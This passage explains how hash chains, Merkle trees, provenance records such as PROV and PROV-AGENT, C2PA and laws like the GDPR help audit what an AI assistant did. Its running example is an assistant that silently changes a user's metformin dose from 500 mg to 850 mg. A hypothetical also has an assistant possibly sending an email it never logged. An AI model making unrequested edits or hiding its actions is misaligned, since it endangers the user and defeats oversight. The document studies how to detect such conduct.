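A *Merkle tree* shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the program hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the four results to get two hashes, then one, called the root, which depends on all eight entries.

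Suppose the woman has the third entry and a trusted copy of the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the log's keeper sends her only three hashes:

- the hash of the fourth entry, which she combines with the hash of the third
- the combined hash of the first and second entries, which she joins to that result
- the combined hash of the fifth to eighth entries, which gives her the root

If her result matches her copy of the root, the third entry is in the log exactly as she has it.

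Each further level of the tree doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes can prove membership among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes up 640 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison, proving that one event was in a log of 80 million could take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, but took about 3 KB with their tree.

A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, with new ones only at the end. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, states that this proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels, or 21 for a million entries. Their system publishes logs of the certificates that identify websites, so a site's owner can check for certificates they never requested. They note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

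A company could use such a tree to let each user check her own entries without receiving anyone else's. However, the hash of a short, predictable text can reveal that text. Metformin tablets, for example, come in only a few strengths, so someone who saw the hash of a prescription line could hash every likely version until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

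### What an intact log does not prove

The entry for the metformin edit passes all of these checks because the assistant did change 500 mg to 850 mg. The log is proof that nobody has altered the entry since someone stored the outside hash, but not that 850 mg is the right dose or that the woman wanted the change. She needs to check the dose against the packet or the pharmacy's record, and her original request is the best evidence of what she wanted.

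An intact log can also be false from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it attributed an invented sentence to the model. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the records after the harness wrote them. Comparison with the second record exposed the false records in every run.

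A log can therefore disprove a claim more easily than prove one. A single reliable entry disproves the claim that the assistant never changed a dose, but the absence of such an entry supports the claim only if something else shows that the log contains every change. In Zhao's hypothetical case, the assistant's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail system lists four. The assistant may have sent the fourth without logging it, the entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao classes such cases as undecidable and recommends stating which missing record would have settled them.

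The woman could face the same uncertainty if the storage system recorded four changes to her health file and the harness recorded three. She might not be able to tell whether she made the fourth change herself, unless the storage system also recorded which program saved the file.

### Tracing where information came from

A log lists events in order, but the woman may want to work backwards from "850 mg" to its source. This is what provenance records are for. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for them called PROV. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, describe its three basic elements:

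- An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as one version of a file.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

In a shortened form of PROV's notation, the health file's history might include these statements:

```
used(sorting, file_before)
wasGeneratedBy(file_after, sorting)
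wasDerivedFrom(file_after, file_before)
wasAssociatedWith(sorting, assistant)
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, woman)
```

If the assistant had also read an email from the clinic, another statement would record that the sorting used the email. But using something doesn't mean the result came from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painting does not derive from that paint, even though the painter used it.

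This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because anything in its context could have influenced any line it wrote. A provenance record can show that the assistant had read the clinic's email, but not that the 850 mg figure came from it. Still, if no source the assistant read mentions 850 mg, the model probably introduced the figure itself.

The statements above treat each version of the file as one entity, so they would be the same if the assistant had only reordered the lines. PROV also allows each line to be an entity with its own history, which would link the new metformin line to the old one, but somebody would have to build software that records this.

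### Provenance records for AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It records each tool the agent runs, each call to a model, the prompt and response, and the model's name and settings. It links these records to the data that went in and came out, so a user can trace which input led to a decision or which later results a wrong answer affected.

Researchers tested the recording software on a system that controls a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A language model chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice influences the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the part. The researchers showed how a user could trace a bad result back through these choices. They called the evaluation preliminary, and it didn't measure how often people found the source of an error. The software records a tool's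 use only if a programmer has marked that tool for recording, so an unmarked tool could change a file without leaving a record.

The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that PROV-AGENT is too narrow for science because many models that steer experiments have no prompts. It recommends recording the model's state, the rule that turned its output into an action, and the consequences. For a personal assistant, prompts and responses would cover more of what matters, but the rule is still worth recording. A record of the rule would show, for instance, whether the harness saved the new dose because the woman approved it or because she had earlier chosen to allow all edits.

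The most prominent provenance scheme for photographs and videos comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that supports the scheme attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, including a hash of the content. It then adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each later program can add its own signed record that refers to the previous one.

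If an assistant retouched a family photograph with such a program, the file could carry a signed note of the edit. If someone later changed the picture without updating the record, the picture would no longer match the hash. But anyone can remove the record, and some websites do so when users upload pictures, so a photograph without one may or may not have been edited. The signature also shows only who vouched for the history, so a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

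### Signatures that can be replaced

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The US National Security Agency had called such discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

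The announcement doesn't name the affected methods, so people can't tell which existing signatures are at risk. Hash chains are probably safe, because the companies say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of the signature methods in those standards relies entirely on hash functions.

Medical and family records may have to last for decades, so any system that signs them needs a way to change signing methods. Suppose a clinic signed a prescription in 2026 with a method that is later broken. Someone could then forge a prescription, date it 2026, and give it an equally valid signature. To keep the real one credible, its keeper would have to get a new signature or timestamp under a stronger method before the old method was broken.

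That is easier if each record names the method it uses and the software accepts more than one. In the second version of Certificate Transparency, by Laurie and colleagues, logs choose their hash and signature methods from official lists that can change. The woman's printed copy of the latest hash needs no signature, so a broken signature method would not affect it.

### Schneier's case for a separate store

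Schneier proposes a separate store for personal data because building good models and protecting data require different expertise. Each could then improve without waiting for the other. People who controlled their own store could also see what an assistant was using and correct it. He sets six requirements:

1. The store can take in many kinds of data, including messages, transactions and conclusions that other systems have drawn about the user.
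2. Many different AI models can use it.
3. It can prove that its data are accurate, for example to a bank considering a loan.
4. The user decides who may see which parts, can withdraw access quickly, and can look up who has had access.
5. It resists attempts to change the data as well as attempts to read them.
6. People can use it without special security training.

Schneier has a stake in the idea. He works at the company Inrupt on an extension of Solid, Tim Berners-Lee's system that lets people own their data and store it separately from the services that use it. His argument doesn't depend on Inrupt's product, though, and he also mentions a similar proposal by other researchers, the Human Context Protocol.

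The third requirement is the most difficult. A store could prove that a pharmacy supplied the metformin entry and that nobody had changed it since, but not that penicillin gave the woman a rash in 2011 if the only source is her own memory. For entries like that, it could show only who wrote them and when.

Separation alone also wouldn't stop a silent edit, because the woman would have given her assistant permission to write to the store. The store would help if it kept the old version and its own log, and the assistant couldn't change either. The audit Schneier describes lets users see who has accessed their data. To reveal silent edits, it would also have to show what each program changed.

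The store also raises practical problems. Somebody has to run and protect it for decades, and people used to free storage may not want to pay for that. Banks, clinics and the companies that make assistants would all have to connect to it, but they have little reason to until many people use it. Companies that benefit from holding their users' data may prefer not to connect at all.

The privacy objection is at least as serious. Schneier himself calls the contents a "deeply detailed personal dossier", and one successful break-in could expose all of it. Banks and employers might also demand complete, proven records from everyone once some applicants could supply them. A smaller store, holding only health notes and a calendar, would reduce these risks but be less useful to an assistant.

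### The privacy cost of a full log

A log that can explain every change to the health file contains everything the file has ever contained. If the woman deleted a diagnosis she didn't want her family to see, the log would still have it. The log would also include her requests to the assistant and perhaps the emails it had read, so anyone who wanted her medical history would learn more from the log than from the file.

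Deleting old entries would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that avoids this. It encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and stores them separately from the details that the hashes cover. After a set period, it erases the contents, keeps the rest of the entry and records the erasure in the log. The chain still passes its check, and the log still shows that an edit took place, but nobody can read the old text.

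The woman then has to choose how long to keep the contents. Like old versions of a file, contents kept for only 30 days would often be gone by the time she noticed a wrong dose. Keeping them for a year would usually be enough, but she would then be storing a year's worth of sensitive text. She could keep that text on a drive at home and send only the latest hash elsewhere, since nobody could learn anything useful about the entries from the hash. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the details needed for the check. For the health file, these could be the time, the program and the hashes of the old and new versions.

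### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains several rules that bear on silent edits:

- Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay (Article 5(1)(d)).
- They must protect the data against unauthorised processing and against accidental loss, destruction or damage (Article 5(1)(f)).
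- People can obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them (Article 15).
- People can have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16).

Organisations normally have one month to respond to such a request. If an assistant's maker stored the false note "User takes 850 mg of metformin" on its servers, the woman could use these rights to see the note and have it corrected. The right of access would probably also cover log entries about changes to her data. But the GDPR doesn't explicitly require a log of every change, so the company may have none to give her.

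The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes (Article 2(2)(c)), so the woman has no duties under it for her own health file, even if the file mentions her brother's illnesses. The exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the means for such processing (Recital 18). But if she runs both the assistant and its model on her own computer, there may be no company that holds her data and must answer her request.

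Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". These systems include AI used for certain purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems must keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months.

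These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Most systems on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

An assistant that organizes an individual's notes would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require its maker to log the metformin edit. Zhao observes that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A system could therefore log events without recording the old and new text of each line.
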